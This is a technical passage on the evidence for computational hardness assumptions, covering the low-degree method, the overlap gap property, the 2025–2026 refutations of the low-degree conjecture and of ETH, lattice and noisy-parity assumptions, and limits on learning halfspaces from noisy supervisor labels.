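advantage = (mean of f on planted data) / (root mean square of f on random data)

The constant polynomial f = 1 achieves a ratio of 1, so the advantage is at least 1. If a polynomial reliably distinguished planted data from random data, its mean on planted data would be far larger than its typical size on random data. So if the advantage stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of that degree is a reliable test. If it tends to 1, none does noticeably better than guessing. A growing advantage suggests that a reliable test exists but doesn't prove it, because a rare event in the planted data can inflate the mean.

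A simple test takes every triangle of vertices, multiplies the three values between them, and adds up the products. In a random network of a million vertices, this sum has mean zero and typically fluctuates by about 400 million. A planted clique of 100 vertices adds about 160,000, too little to detect against that fluctuation. A clique of 3,000 adds about 4.5 billion, 11 times the typical fluctuation.

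The same calculation works for any pattern of links. On random data, the product of the values in a pattern has mean zero, and its square is always 1. Products for different patterns are uncorrelated. The best polynomial therefore weights each product by its mean on planted data, and the squared advantage is 1 plus the sum of the squares of those means.

Consider a pattern that touches v vertices. If all of them belong to the clique, every link in the pattern is present and the product is 1. If any vertex lies outside the clique, at least one link in the pattern is still a coin toss, so the product averages to zero. The planted mean is therefore the probability that all v vertices are in the clique, which is about (k/n)^v. A pattern of a given shape can sit in about n^v places, up to a constant, so all its copies together contribute about

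n^v × (k/n)^(2v) = (k²/n)^v

When k is well below √n, k²/n is small and larger patterns contribute less. The number of shapes grows with v, but not fast enough to compensate if the degree is around log n. When k is above √n, the contributions grow with v and the sum becomes very large. In the network of a million, a clique of 100 gives k²/n = 0.01, and the squared advantage is only about 1.00005 even when all patterns of up to 20 links are included. A clique of 3,000 gives a ratio of 9, and triangles alone contribute about 120.

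Theorists usually look at polynomial degrees around log n because spectral methods need about that much. Computing a leading eigenvector takes about log n multiplications by the network's table, and each multiplication raises the degree by one. Exhaustive search needs a far higher degree, because checking whether 40 vertices are all linked means multiplying 780 values.

The calculation proves that low-degree polynomials fail. Researchers rely on the low-degree conjecture to conclude that every polynomial-time algorithm fails. The conjecture is roughly that, for sufficiently symmetric and noisy problems, if polynomials of degree around log n fail, so do all efficient algorithms. Buhai and colleagues disproved a general version of it, but the method remains popular, partly because a theorist can often do the calculation for a new problem fairly quickly.

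### The overlap gap property

Some problems have no planted structure, only better and worse solutions. One is the search for a large clique in a random network, where the greedy algorithm finds a clique only half the maximum size. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) describes a geometric obstacle to doing better. A problem has the overlap gap property if any two near-optimal solutions are either very similar or very different.

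Large cliques have this property, and a short count shows why. Write L for log2 n, and consider pairs of cliques that each have 1.8L vertices, which is 90 percent of the maximum of about 2L, and that share xL of them. The expected number of such pairs is about

2^(L² × (0.36 − x + x²/2))

This is the number of ways to choose the vertices multiplied by the probability that all the necessary links are present. The exponent is positive when x is near 0 or near 1.8, but negative between about 0.47 and 1.53. So for very large n, some pairs of large cliques share few vertices and others share nearly all of them, but almost certainly no pair shares between about 26 and 85 percent.

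This blocks any stable algorithm, meaning one whose output changes only slightly when its input changes slightly. Suppose such an algorithm finds a clique of size 1.8L in a random network, and keeps finding one as the coin is tossed again for one pair of vertices at a time, until the whole network is new. The final network is independent of the original, and a similar count shows that the final clique shares at most about 20 percent of its vertices with the first. The overlap with the first clique starts at 100 percent and changes only slightly at each step, so at some stage it must lie between 26 and 85 percent. But no two cliques of this size can overlap by an amount in that range, even if they come from different stages, so the algorithm must have failed at some stage.

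Comparing two solutions in this way only rules out finding cliques larger than about 85 percent of the maximum size. Researchers found the same limit for local algorithms that search for large sets of vertices with no edges between them in sparse random graphs. These algorithms decide whether to include each vertex by looking at its surroundings. According to *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025), later work lowered this limit to half the maximum size, which local algorithms can reach.

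*Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits* (2020) used the property to prove limits on low-degree polynomials and Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent. The property doesn't rule out Gaussian elimination, because changing a single equation can change the entire solution. These problems have no planted signal, so the results limit how good a solution an algorithm can find, not how much of a hidden signal it can recover.

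Still, the geometric approach is closely related to the others. *An Optimized Franz-Parisi Criterion and Its Equivalence with SQ Lower Bounds* (Chen, Misiakiewicz and colleagues, 2025) proves that under mild conditions a hardness criterion from statistical physics, based on the overlap between possible signals, is equivalent to statistical query lower bounds, and for noise-tolerant problems also to low-degree lower bounds. Agreement among these methods on such a problem therefore shouldn't count as several independent confirmations.

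| Kind of evidence | Algorithms it rules out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction from planted clique | All polynomial-time algorithms | The planted clique conjecture or a variant of it |
| Reduction from NP-hardness | All polynomial-time learners with too few examples, for a specially built class of rules | NP-complete problems have no efficient randomized algorithm |
| Statistical queries | Algorithms that see only approximate averages | Nothing for these algorithms; for all others, that access to single examples doesn't help |
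| Low-degree method | Tests based on polynomials of degree around log n | Nothing for these tests; for all other algorithms, some form of the low-degree conjecture |
| Overlap gap property | Stable algorithms | Nothing once someone has proved the property; for all others, that unstable algorithms do no better |

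## How well have the hardness assumptions held up?

Each of these assumptions is a prediction that nobody will find a fast algorithm for some class of problems. Several such predictions failed in 2025 and 2026, in some cases because AI systems found algorithms that people had missed. The failed predictions include the general low-degree conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that satisfiability takes exponential time. Nobody has refuted the planted clique conjecture.

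### Algorithms that need exact data

Researchers already knew of some exceptions. Statistical query algorithms can't learn parity, but Gaussian elimination learns it almost instantly from error-free examples. Buhai and colleagues point out that lattice reduction, a technique for finding small whole-number solutions to equations, solves some planted problems that the low-degree method predicts to be hard.

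Suppose a data set contains d + 1 points, each with d measurements. Along one hidden direction, every point sits at exactly +1 or −1, and in all other directions the points follow a bell curve. Low-degree and sum-of-squares methods fail with so few points. But because there are more points than dimensions, a computer can always find weights, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of the points zero. With the same weights, the weighted sum of the hidden +1s and −1s is also zero. The signs are therefore a small whole-number solution to one equation with known coefficients, and lattice reduction finds it in polynomial time.

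This works only if the data are exact. With 100 measurements there are about 10^30 patterns of signs, and many of them bring the weighted sum very close to zero. Singling out the right one requires knowing the positions to at least roughly 30 decimal places, and any realistic noise destroys that precision.

Noise harms Gaussian elimination because the method adds equations together, which compounds their errors. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a sum of 50 equations is right only about 50.0007 percent of the time. Another approach is to keep drawing batches of equations until one has no errors. With 100 hidden bits, a batch of 100 equations is free of errors about once in 38,000 draws, so a computer will soon find one. With 1,000 bits, a batch of 1,000 equations is free of errors about once in 6 × 10^45 draws.

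### The low-degree conjecture

Theorists dealt with these exceptions by building noise into the conjecture. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, gives the standard version for networks. It compares a planted network with a purely random one, and it makes two assumptions:

- Relabeling the vertices does not change the planted distribution.
- For some constant c > 0, the advantage of polynomials up to degree (log n)^(1+c) stays bounded as n grows.

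Suppose each link of the planted network has a fixed probability ε of being replaced by a fresh coin toss. The conjecture was that for every ε between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time test can tell the two kinds of network apart after this change with error rates that shrink to zero.

The symmetry condition is there to rule out counterexamples built from error-correcting codes. Any small set of positions in a random codeword can look like coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials can't distinguish the codeword from random bits, but a fast decoder can, even after some corruption. Shuffling the vertices scrambles the positions the decoder needs.

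In May 2025 Buhai and colleagues refuted a broader version, in which failure at higher degrees implies longer running times. They hid a curve in a network. About half the vertices each store one point of the curve, written in binary as links to a small group of special vertices. All other links are set by coin tosses, and a random relabeling hides which vertices are special. Because the curve has many unknown coefficients, any small set of its points looks random, so polynomials of degree up to n^(1−6ε) have no advantage.

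Their algorithm guesses which vertices are special and in what order, then reads off the points. It passes these to a list decoder, a tool from coding theory that finds every curve running through enough of the points, even if most are wrong. A network of a million vertices would have about 40 special ones, and if noise replaced 1 percent of the links, about two-thirds of the points would survive. The guessing takes n^(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. This is quasi-polynomial time, whereas the conjecture predicted nearly exponential time.

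The same paper contains a polynomial-time example, in which the random data are no longer independent coin tosses. The null data are matrices whose eigenvalues are all zero or negative, and the planted matrix has one tiny positive eigenvalue. Computing the largest eigenvalue tells the two apart, even after noise is added, but polynomials of degree about n^(1/3) can't. Theorists had commonly assumed that polynomials of degree around log n can do whatever spectral methods can. That holds when the planted eigenvalue clearly stands out, but not when the gap is this small.

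In July 2026, Mao disproved the standard polynomial-time version, with help from several ChatGPT models, using a construction that removes the need to guess. Each vertex has a hidden point, a string of a few times log2 n bits. For any fixed vertex, its link to another vertex is a simple formula in the other vertex's hidden point. Small sets of links still look exactly like coin tosses.

The test picks a few dozen "anchor" vertices and √n others. For each of the others, it lists the links to the anchors as 0s and 1s, then adds products of those entries to the list. In a random network, these extended lists are almost certainly linearly independent, meaning no combination of them cancels out. In the planted network, every entry, including the products, is a fairly simple formula in a short hidden string. There are too few such formulas for all the lists to be independent, and Gaussian elimination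 finds the dependence.

This test still works with noise because each list depends on only a few dozen links. With 50 anchors and 1 percent of links replaced, about 60 percent of the lists are untouched. For large enough networks and low enough noise, the untouched lists are dependent by themselves, and adding corrupted lists can't make a dependent set independent. The test takes time proportional to the number of possible links.

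An extra condition might save the conjecture, but nobody has found a good one. Requiring more symmetry, so that any shuffling of the individual links leaves the planted distribution unchanged, is too restrictive. Mao cites a theorem that under this condition, if polynomials of high enough degree fail, then no test works after noise, however slow. Problems that meet the condition therefore have no computational gap, and planted clique isn't one of them, because shuffling its links would break up the clique. Mao suggests excluding algebraic structure that a fast test can still detect after noise. Stated generally, that condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and Mao leaves open how to state it naturally.

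The refutations weaken only the inference that a problem hard for low-degree polynomials is hard for all fast algorithms. For planted clique, Buhai and colleagues think that decades of failed attempts may be as strong as any other evidence of hardness, but they advise significant caution for new and little-studied problems. Any model of a real supervision problem would be new, so a low-degree calculation alone would be weak evidence that the problem is hard.

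In April 2026, Błasiok, Lou and colleagues gave a counterexample to a related conjecture in *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026). The conjecture concerns noisy k-XOR, in which each equation gives the parity of k hidden bits and some of the equations are wrong. It held that the problem is hard whenever the equations form an expander, meaning that every small group of equations involves many different bits. The researchers built expanders for which a fast decoder succeeds even with a noise rate of one-third. The decoder's running time is polynomial in the number of equations, although that number is quasi-polynomial in the number of bits. The result doesn't affect the assumption that the problem is hard for randomly chosen equations. The encryption scheme by Ghosal and colleagues relies on both planted clique and an expander assumption. The counterexample doesn't cover their version of the expander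 assumption, which uses a larger number system, but Błasiok and colleagues regard it as a warning.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each clause contains three variables, and it held that every algorithm needs time at least 2^(cn) for n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. OpenAI released a refutation in October 2026, with a proof in the checker Lean, and Anthropic released another. As Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length k and also counts the solutions. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the formula multiplied by

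2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C that depends on k. The exponent eventually drops below every fixed fraction of n, which is what the hypothesis ruled out.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of the method with three on/off switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, we can't count each rule's solutions separately and multiply. The algorithm replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, which makes the count 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the problem splits into two parts with three solutions and one solution, for a count of 3 × 1 = 3. From that value and the slope of −2, the algorithm works back to the true count of 5 at T = 0. In a large formula,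 it makes the problem split at several values of T and reconstructs a curve from the counts there.

The result does not extend to many other problems. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set among the problems that do become subexponential, but finds no such consequence for several problems whose solution must be connected. A natural encoding of connectedness needs on the order of n log n variables, and the extra log n factor cancels the saving.

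The refutation removes the basis for one result about learning, the sharper of Blanc and colleagues' two gaps, because that result relied on the hypothesis. Their weaker gap is unaffected.

An intermediate version probably survives too. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which says that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) on inputs of length L, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it, and most lower bounds that relied on the old hypothesis carry over with a slightly smaller exponent. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis also holds for randomized algorithms, the same theorem implies that a learner with about n^0.99 examples in Blanc and colleagues' construction still needs roughly 2^(n^0.99) time.

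### Large inputs and real inputs

The refutation has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's settings that the algorithm behind the main theorem tries every possibility on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Using a different approach, Dias and Lima found that for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof's guaranteed running time beats exhaustive search only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. Faster simulation of quantum computers is one possible application, but *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) concludes that the algorithms are unlikely to be practical.

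An asymptotic assumption can turn out to be false without making any problem that people will ever meet easier to solve. It can also be true when problems of a practical size are easy. Researchers believe that noisy parity is hard as the number of bits grows, but with 100 bits and 10 percent noise, repeated Gaussian elimination solves it quickly. A conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm exists doesn't determine how hard a problem is for a network of exactly a million vertices or a program of a certain length. Finding out whether an overseer can solve a problem at a particular size requires an estimate of the number of steps at that size, including the constants.

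Fortnow makes the same point about P versus NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P might differ from NP while existing software handles the cases people care about.

### How good were the experts' guesses?

Two other popular assumptions were disproved in the same month as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. One concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published a two-year-old draft in which he had described all three assumptions as widely believed. For the three-number problem, the exponent in the running time fell only from 2 to 1.9992. On a list of a billion numbers, that would save under 2 percent of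 the time, even ignoring constant factors.

By contrast, OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture concerns systems of equations of the form x − y = b modulo a large prime. It says that when some assignment satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding one that satisfies even 1 percent is NP-hard. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists the result among those formalized in Lean. Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with others, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. The abstract in Aaronson's *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026) identifies a new kind of code as the main innovation. Aaronson recalls that many of Moshkovitz's colleagues had doubted the conjecture.

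In these four cases, experts mostly believed three statements that turned out to be false and disagreed about one that turned out to be true. The sample is small, and people chose to write about these cases because something dramatic had happened. Still, they suggest that wide belief alone is weaker evidence than theorists used to think, particularly for claims about exact running times. The unique games theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove any of the gaps in planted problems.

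P versus NP remains open. Aaronson says that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems and solved about a tenth of them. P versus NP was not among those solved, though he says OpenAI surely tried it. Gasarch gives a reason to trust P ≠ NP more than the assumptions that fell: a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and no comparable theorem supports the exact exponents.

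### Lattices, noisy parity and planted clique

Some proofs that a learning task is hard assume that learning with errors is hard. This is the problem of recovering hidden numbers from linear equations that are each slightly off. According to Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, its main attraction is that its average-case hardness follows from worst-case assumptions. An algorithm that solved typical instances could be used to solve certain lattice problems on every input.

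In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity, which makes encryption faster. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm doesn't break the current US standards. In learning theory, it puts at risk the assumptions that quantum computers can't efficiently solve these structured problems. It doesn't directly affect proofs that start from plain learning with errors, which lacks the extra structure.

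A hardness result from August 2026 adds little support for the assumption that plain learning with errors is hard. The Quantum Insider's *OpenAI Says Next-Generation Model Solved 10 Major Open Problems in Quantum Complexity* describes a direct reduction from 3-SAT to the problem of finding the lattice point closest to a given position. The reduction concerns worst-case hardness, and learning with errors depends on the hardness of much looser approximations.

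Noisy parity lacks the full worst-case support that learning with errors has. According to *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, earlier worst-case results fall well short of the hardness that public-key encryption requires. No algorithm from 2026 broke the assumption. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gives the first subexponential method for certifying that noisy equations contain no planted solution, but methods for detecting one had reached slightly subexponential time years earlier. *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise* (Shiu, 2026) tries a quantum approach that is unlikely to recover the hidden bits directly but may generate new noisy equations.

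Kunisky and Mao's 2026 improvements for planted clique lowered only the constant in front of √n, which leaves the conjecture intact. Ghosal and colleagues assume that even algorithms somewhat slower than polynomial time fail, with running times up to n^((log n)^α) for some α between 0 and 1.

### A ranking

The order below is a judgement, and the middle places are debatable. It starts with the best-supported assumption.

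1. **P ≠ NP.** If P equalled NP, every other surviving assumption on this list would be false, so none of them can be more likely to hold.
2. **Plain learning with errors.** It has worst-case backing, and cryptographers have strong reasons to attack it.
3. **Noisy parity with random equations.** It has also survived long study by cryptographers, but has only partial worst-case backing.
4. **Planted clique below √n.** It has no known worst-case backing, and a quasi-polynomial algorithm already exists. In its favour, a fast enough algorithm for any of the problems that theorists have reduced it to would also break planted clique, so failures on those problems count as support.
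5. **The Satisfiability Hypothesis.** It is over 35 years old, but the techniques that defeated its stronger relative are only weeks old, and researchers have had little time to push them further.
6. **Hardness inferred from a low-degree calculation alone.** The general conjecture behind this inference is false, so its reliability depends on how closely the new problem resembles well-studied ones.

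## What if the signal arrives as labels from an unreliable supervisor?

The share of wrong labels is a poor predictor of how hard it is to learn from a supervisor's labels. An efficient learner can recover a linear rule almost perfectly when the supervisor is wrong at random 30 percent of the time. But no known efficient algorithm is guaranteed to do much better than random guessing if her errors can fall on any examples, even if she is wrong only 3 percent of the time.

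### Labels that are sometimes coin tosses

*More Supervision, Less Computation* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) calculates how label quality affects the statistical-computational gap. In the code reviewer example, suppose each program comes with d measurements. These follow a bell curve of the same shape for sound and faulty programs, but the two curves may have different centers. If the centers differ, they do so in only s of the d measurements. The reviewer gives the true label with probability α and otherwise tosses a coin, so her label is right with probability (1 + α)/2. A learner has to decide from n labeled programs whether the centers differ. The signal strength γ is the squared distance between the centers, relative to the noise.

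When s is small compared with √d, the smallest detectable signal, up to constants, is

- with unlimited computing: the smaller of √(s log d / n) and s log d / (α² n)
- with an efficient algorithm: the smaller of √(s² / n) and s log d / (α² n)

The second term is the same in both lines and comes from a test that compares each measurement's average among programs labeled sound with its average among programs labeled faulty. Coin-toss labels mix the two groups and shrink the difference by a factor of α, which is why α² appears. The test is fast because it checks one measurement at a time.

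The first term comes from ignoring the labels. A mixture of two groups is more spread out along the direction that separates them, so a learner can look for a sparse direction with extra variance. This problem is nearly the same as sparse PCA and has the same kind of gap. The fast test here checks the variance of each measurement separately.

Suppose there are a million measurements, of which 100 differ, and 100,000 labeled programs. Ignoring constants, the formulas give these thresholds:

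| Share of labels that are right | Smallest detectable signal, unlimited computing | Smallest detectable signal, efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 65% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 90% | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 100% | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Labels that are up to about 60 percent accurate don't help either kind of learner. Between about 60 and 67 percent, they help only the efficient learner, and above that range the gap between the two learners is gone. In general, labels start to help the efficient learner when α reaches (log² d / n)^(1/4), and the gap closes when α reaches (s log d / n)^(1/4). At the second threshold, the reviewer has copied the true label for about 34,000 of the 100,000 programs, but a learner with unlimited time could do about as well without any labels.

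Raising the reviewer's accuracy from 60 to 70 percent lowers the efficient threshold by a factor of 3.7 and the information-theoretic threshold by a factor of only 1.4. A company that counted only the information in the labels would therefore underestimate the value of a better reviewer.

The efficient boundary doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, but it applies only to statistical query algorithms. In the middle range, there is a logarithmic gap between the proven limit and what the best algorithm achieves. The same limits apply to estimating how the two centers differ.

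### Parity with noise

In that model, a learner with bad labels could learn from the measurements instead, but in noisy parity the inputs are random bits, so only the labels contain signal. Suppose each input has 1,000 bits, and the supervisor gets 10 percent of the labels wrong at random.

The uncertainty that the errors add to each label is

H(0.1) = −0.1 × log2(0.1) − 0.9 × log2(0.9) ≈ 0.469 bits

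So each label conveys at most 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the rule. The rule consists of 1,000 yes-or-no choices, so a learner needs at least 1,000 / 0.531 ≈ 1,883 labels.

Exhaustive search needs only slightly more labels. The true rule disagrees with about 10 percent of the labels, while a wrong rule typically disagrees with half. The probability that a given wrong rule disagrees with only 10 percent of m labels is about 2^(−0.531m). There are 2^1000 rules, so the expected number of wrong rules that fit this well drops below one at the same 1,883 labels. A few hundred more allow for chance variation in the number of errors. But checking every rule takes over 10^300 steps.

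According to *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024), the fastest known algorithm is by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, and its running time is 2 to a power of order n / log n. Errors build up as equations are added together, so the algorithm adds only a few at a time. With 10 percent noise, the correlation between a sum of t equations and the truth is 0.8^t.

One version would split the 1,000 bits into eight blocks of 125. The learner finds pairs of examples that agree on the first block and adds them, which cancels those bits. After seven rounds, each remaining equation is a sum of 128 original ones and involves only the last 125 bits. Each equation is right just 50.00000000002 percent of the time, but with enough of them the learner can work out those bits. The whole procedure takes roughly 10^40 steps and over 10^38 labels.

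Nobody has that many labels, but *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) describes a variant by Lyubashevsky that needs only n^(1+ε), for any fixed ε > 0, though it takes time 2 to a power of order n / log log n. Guessing an error-free batch also becomes harder when labels are scarce. If a learner has only 1,900 labels and 190 are wrong, a random batch of 1,000 is error-free about once in 10^67 draws.

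More accurate labels also make this problem easier when the number of bits is fixed. With fresh labels and 1 percent noise, a batch of 1,000 is free of errors about once in 23,000 draws, instead of once in 6 × 10^45, so an ordinary computer could solve the problem. But at any fixed noise rate, the problem becomes hard again as the number of bits grows.

A gap can remain even when every label is right, if there are too few labels. Suppose the learner knows that the rule involves only 10 of the 1,000 bits. There are about 10^23 such rules, so 80 or 90 correct labels are enough to identify the right one. Gaussian elimination doesn't use this knowledge and needs about 1,000 labels. In *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015), the fastest method listed for so few labels takes time roughly proportional to the number of ways to choose 5 bits, half the number in the rule, from the 1,000.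 That number is about 8 × 10^12, which is still practical, but it grows quickly as the rule involves more bits.

### Errors that vary from input to input

A reviewer finds some programs harder to judge than others. Theorists model this with Massart noise, in which the label of input x is wrong with probability η(x). This probability can vary arbitrarily between inputs but never exceeds a bound η below one half. The learner doesn't know which inputs have higher error rates. It tries to learn a linear classifier, or halfspace, which multiplies each measurement of the input by a hidden weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

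Suppose the reviewer is always right on nine-tenths of programs and wrong 30 percent of the time on the remaining tenth. The true rule disagrees with 0.1 × 30 = 3 percent of her labels, and no predictor can disagree with fewer. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) quotes a formula for how many labels are enough for a learner with unlimited time. With 1,000 measurements per program, the formula gives about 3 million labels, up to a constant factor, to get within one percentage point of the 3 percent minimum.

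For decades, nobody knew an efficient algorithm that could guarantee even 49 percent error when η was 1 percent. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, found one whose predictions disagree with at most a fraction η + ε of the labels, for any distribution of inputs and any ε > 0. In the earlier example, that bound is about 30 percent, ten times the optimum.

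The algorithm minimizes an objective that penalizes each misclassified example in proportion to its distance from the rule's boundary and rewards each correctly classified one at a lower rate. With suitable rates, the expected contribution of an example is

distance from the boundary × (chance that its label disagrees with the prediction − 0.3)

The true rule disagrees with any given label at most 30 percent of the time. If the learner uses a number slightly above 0.3, the true rule makes the objective negative, so the rule that minimizes the objective does too. A rule can make the objective negative only if it disagrees with fewer than about 30 percent of the labels beyond some distance from its boundary. The algorithm finds such a distance, keeps the rule's predictions beyond it, and repeats the process on the remaining examples, which produces a list of linear rules to apply in order.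 In any region, the algorithm can't distinguish a 30 percent disagreement caused by the reviewer's errors from one caused by its own, so it accepts that rate of disagreement.

The learning algorithm has to work region by region. The same paper shows that minimizing a single convex objective over all the examples, as logistic regression does, can do no better than guessing under Massart noise, even if every example lies well away from the true boundary.

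These error rates count disagreements with the reviewer's labels, but an overseer cares about how often the predictor is wrong. If the reviewer is wrong on 3 percent of programs and a predictor disagrees with 30 percent of her labels, the predictor is wrong on between 27 and 33 percent of programs. (Without knowing her overall error rate, we can guarantee only that the predictor's true error rate is at most 2η + ε, or about 60 percent.) Using her labels would be far more accurate than using the predictor, if she had time to label every program.

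The guarantee would be better if she made more mistakes but spread them evenly. Suppose she mislabels each program with probability 30 percent. Then no predictor can disagree with fewer than 30 percent of her labels, and efficient algorithms can get arbitrarily close to that minimum. A predictor that is wrong on a share x of programs disagrees with 30 percent + 0.4x of the labels, so one that disagrees with 30.4 percent is wrong on only 1 percent of programs. A learner can correct for this noise because it affects every example in the same known way. That correction no longer works if nine-tenths of the labels become perfect but the learner doesn't know which.

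The gap in this example exists only because the learner doesn't know where the supervisor is unreliable. If she flagged the difficult tenth of the programs, the learner could fit one rule to those, where the noise is uniform, and another to the rest, where there is no noise. Efficient algorithms exist for both tasks, and together they get arbitrarily close to the 3 percent optimum.

### Can a better algorithm beat 30 percent?

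Nasser and Tiegel proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can guarantee an error below η for every distribution of inputs, once there are enough measurements. This holds even if every error rate is either 0 or η, as in the example, and even if the unreliable share of inputs is far below a tenth. The 2019 algorithm is a statistical query algorithm, so its guarantee is the best possible within that class.

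In Nasser and Tiegel's hard cases, a share 1 − η of the labels are positive. Most of the negative examples lie in narrow bands along one hidden direction, where no positive examples occur. In every other direction, both kinds follow the same bell curve. Nasser and Tiegel placed the bands so that the mean, the variance and many higher moments are nearly the same for both kinds. A learner given only averages can't find the hidden direction, so it does no better than answering "positive" every time, which disagrees with a share η of the labels. A rule based on bands becomes linear when products of measurements are added to the data as extra measurements.

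The same theorem covers η = 1/2. If a supervisor labels all but a tiny share of inputs perfectly and guesses on the rest, a statistical query algorithm still can't guarantee an error noticeably below 50 percent. The problem becomes easy only when errors are so rare that the learner can gather enough examples with no errors among them.

*Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) extended the barrier to all polynomial-time algorithms, assuming that learning with errors takes nearly exponential time. The reduction turns samples of that lattice problem into labeled examples. If the samples contain a hidden secret, the labels follow a linear rule with a little Massart noise, while random samples produce labels that have almost nothing to do with the inputs. A good learner could therefore be used to tell the two kinds of samples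 apart.

This bound is looser than the statistical query one. It rules out only errors below some fixed fraction of η, so an algorithm outside the statistical query class might still get below 30 percent in the example. The reduction starts from plain learning with errors, which the structured-lattice algorithm of November 2026 doesn't directly affect. *OpenAI Math* (2026) lists 40 groups of AI-generated results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles concerns noisy halfspaces.

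### Arbitrary errors

In agnostic learning, the labels can be wrong on any inputs, in any pattern, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best linear rule. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) cites a 2016 result by Daniely that, for arbitrary inputs, no efficient statistical query algorithm can get noticeably below 50 percent error, even when some linear rule fits almost every label. The same is true of all polynomial-time algorithms under an average-case assumption about random logical formulas.

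The table compares four supervisors, ignoring errors that a learner can make as small as it likes.

| Supervisor's errors | Best possible disagreement with her labels | Efficient guarantee against her labels | Efficient guarantee against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% at random on every input | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 30% at random on an unknown tenth of inputs | 3% | 30% | 33% |
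| Arbitrary errors on 3% of inputs | 3% | About 50% | About 50% |

In the last row, some of the signal is missing altogether. Suppose two linear rules differ on 3 percent of inputs. A supervisor who follows the first rule perfectly gives the same labels as one who means to follow the second but gets that 3 percent wrong. No amount of computation can tell these cases apart. This can't happen under Massart noise, because the correct label is always the more likely one.

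Nobody has proved that agnostic learning of general circuits is NP-hard when the learner can output any efficient program. *Witness Encryption and NP-hardness of Learning* (Goldberg and Kabanets, 2025) connects this question to witness encryption, which locks a message so that anyone with the solution to a given puzzle can read it. Suppose we encrypt many random bits under one puzzle and give the learner each encrypted bit as an input, with the original bit as its label. A short program containing the puzzle's solution can predict every label, but if the puzzle has no solution, no efficient program beats guessing. A learner that predicts well whenever a short program can would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. So if witness encryption exists for NP-complete puzzles, agnostic learning is NP-hard. The paper also proves the converse for a restricted type of reduction.

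### Inputs that follow a bell curve

All the lower bounds for halfspaces so far allow any distribution of inputs, and the hard cases use carefully built ones. The problems become much easier when the inputs follow a standard bell curve in every direction. According to *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026), an efficient algorithm can then get arbitrarily close to the optimum under Massart noise if the true boundary passes through the center of the data. In the example, its error would approach 3 percent instead of 30.

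If the boundary can lie anywhere, the best known running time is d to a power of order log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed excess error, and statistical query algorithms can't do much better. The difficulty comes from rules that put very few inputs in one class. In *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021), the exponent of d grows with log(1/p), where p is the share of inputs in the rarer class. If the learner has to be accurate enough to notice such rare faults, the exponent is about three times as large when one program in a million is faulty as when one in a hundred is.

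Agnostic learning also becomes easier when inputs follow a bell curve. Diakonikolas and Kane note that reaching the exact optimum is still hard, but efficient algorithms get within a constant factor of it. If the supervisor is wrong on an arbitrary 3 percent of inputs, the learner's error is guaranteed to be at most some fixed multiple of 3 percent, whereas the guarantee for arbitrary inputs was close to a coin toss.

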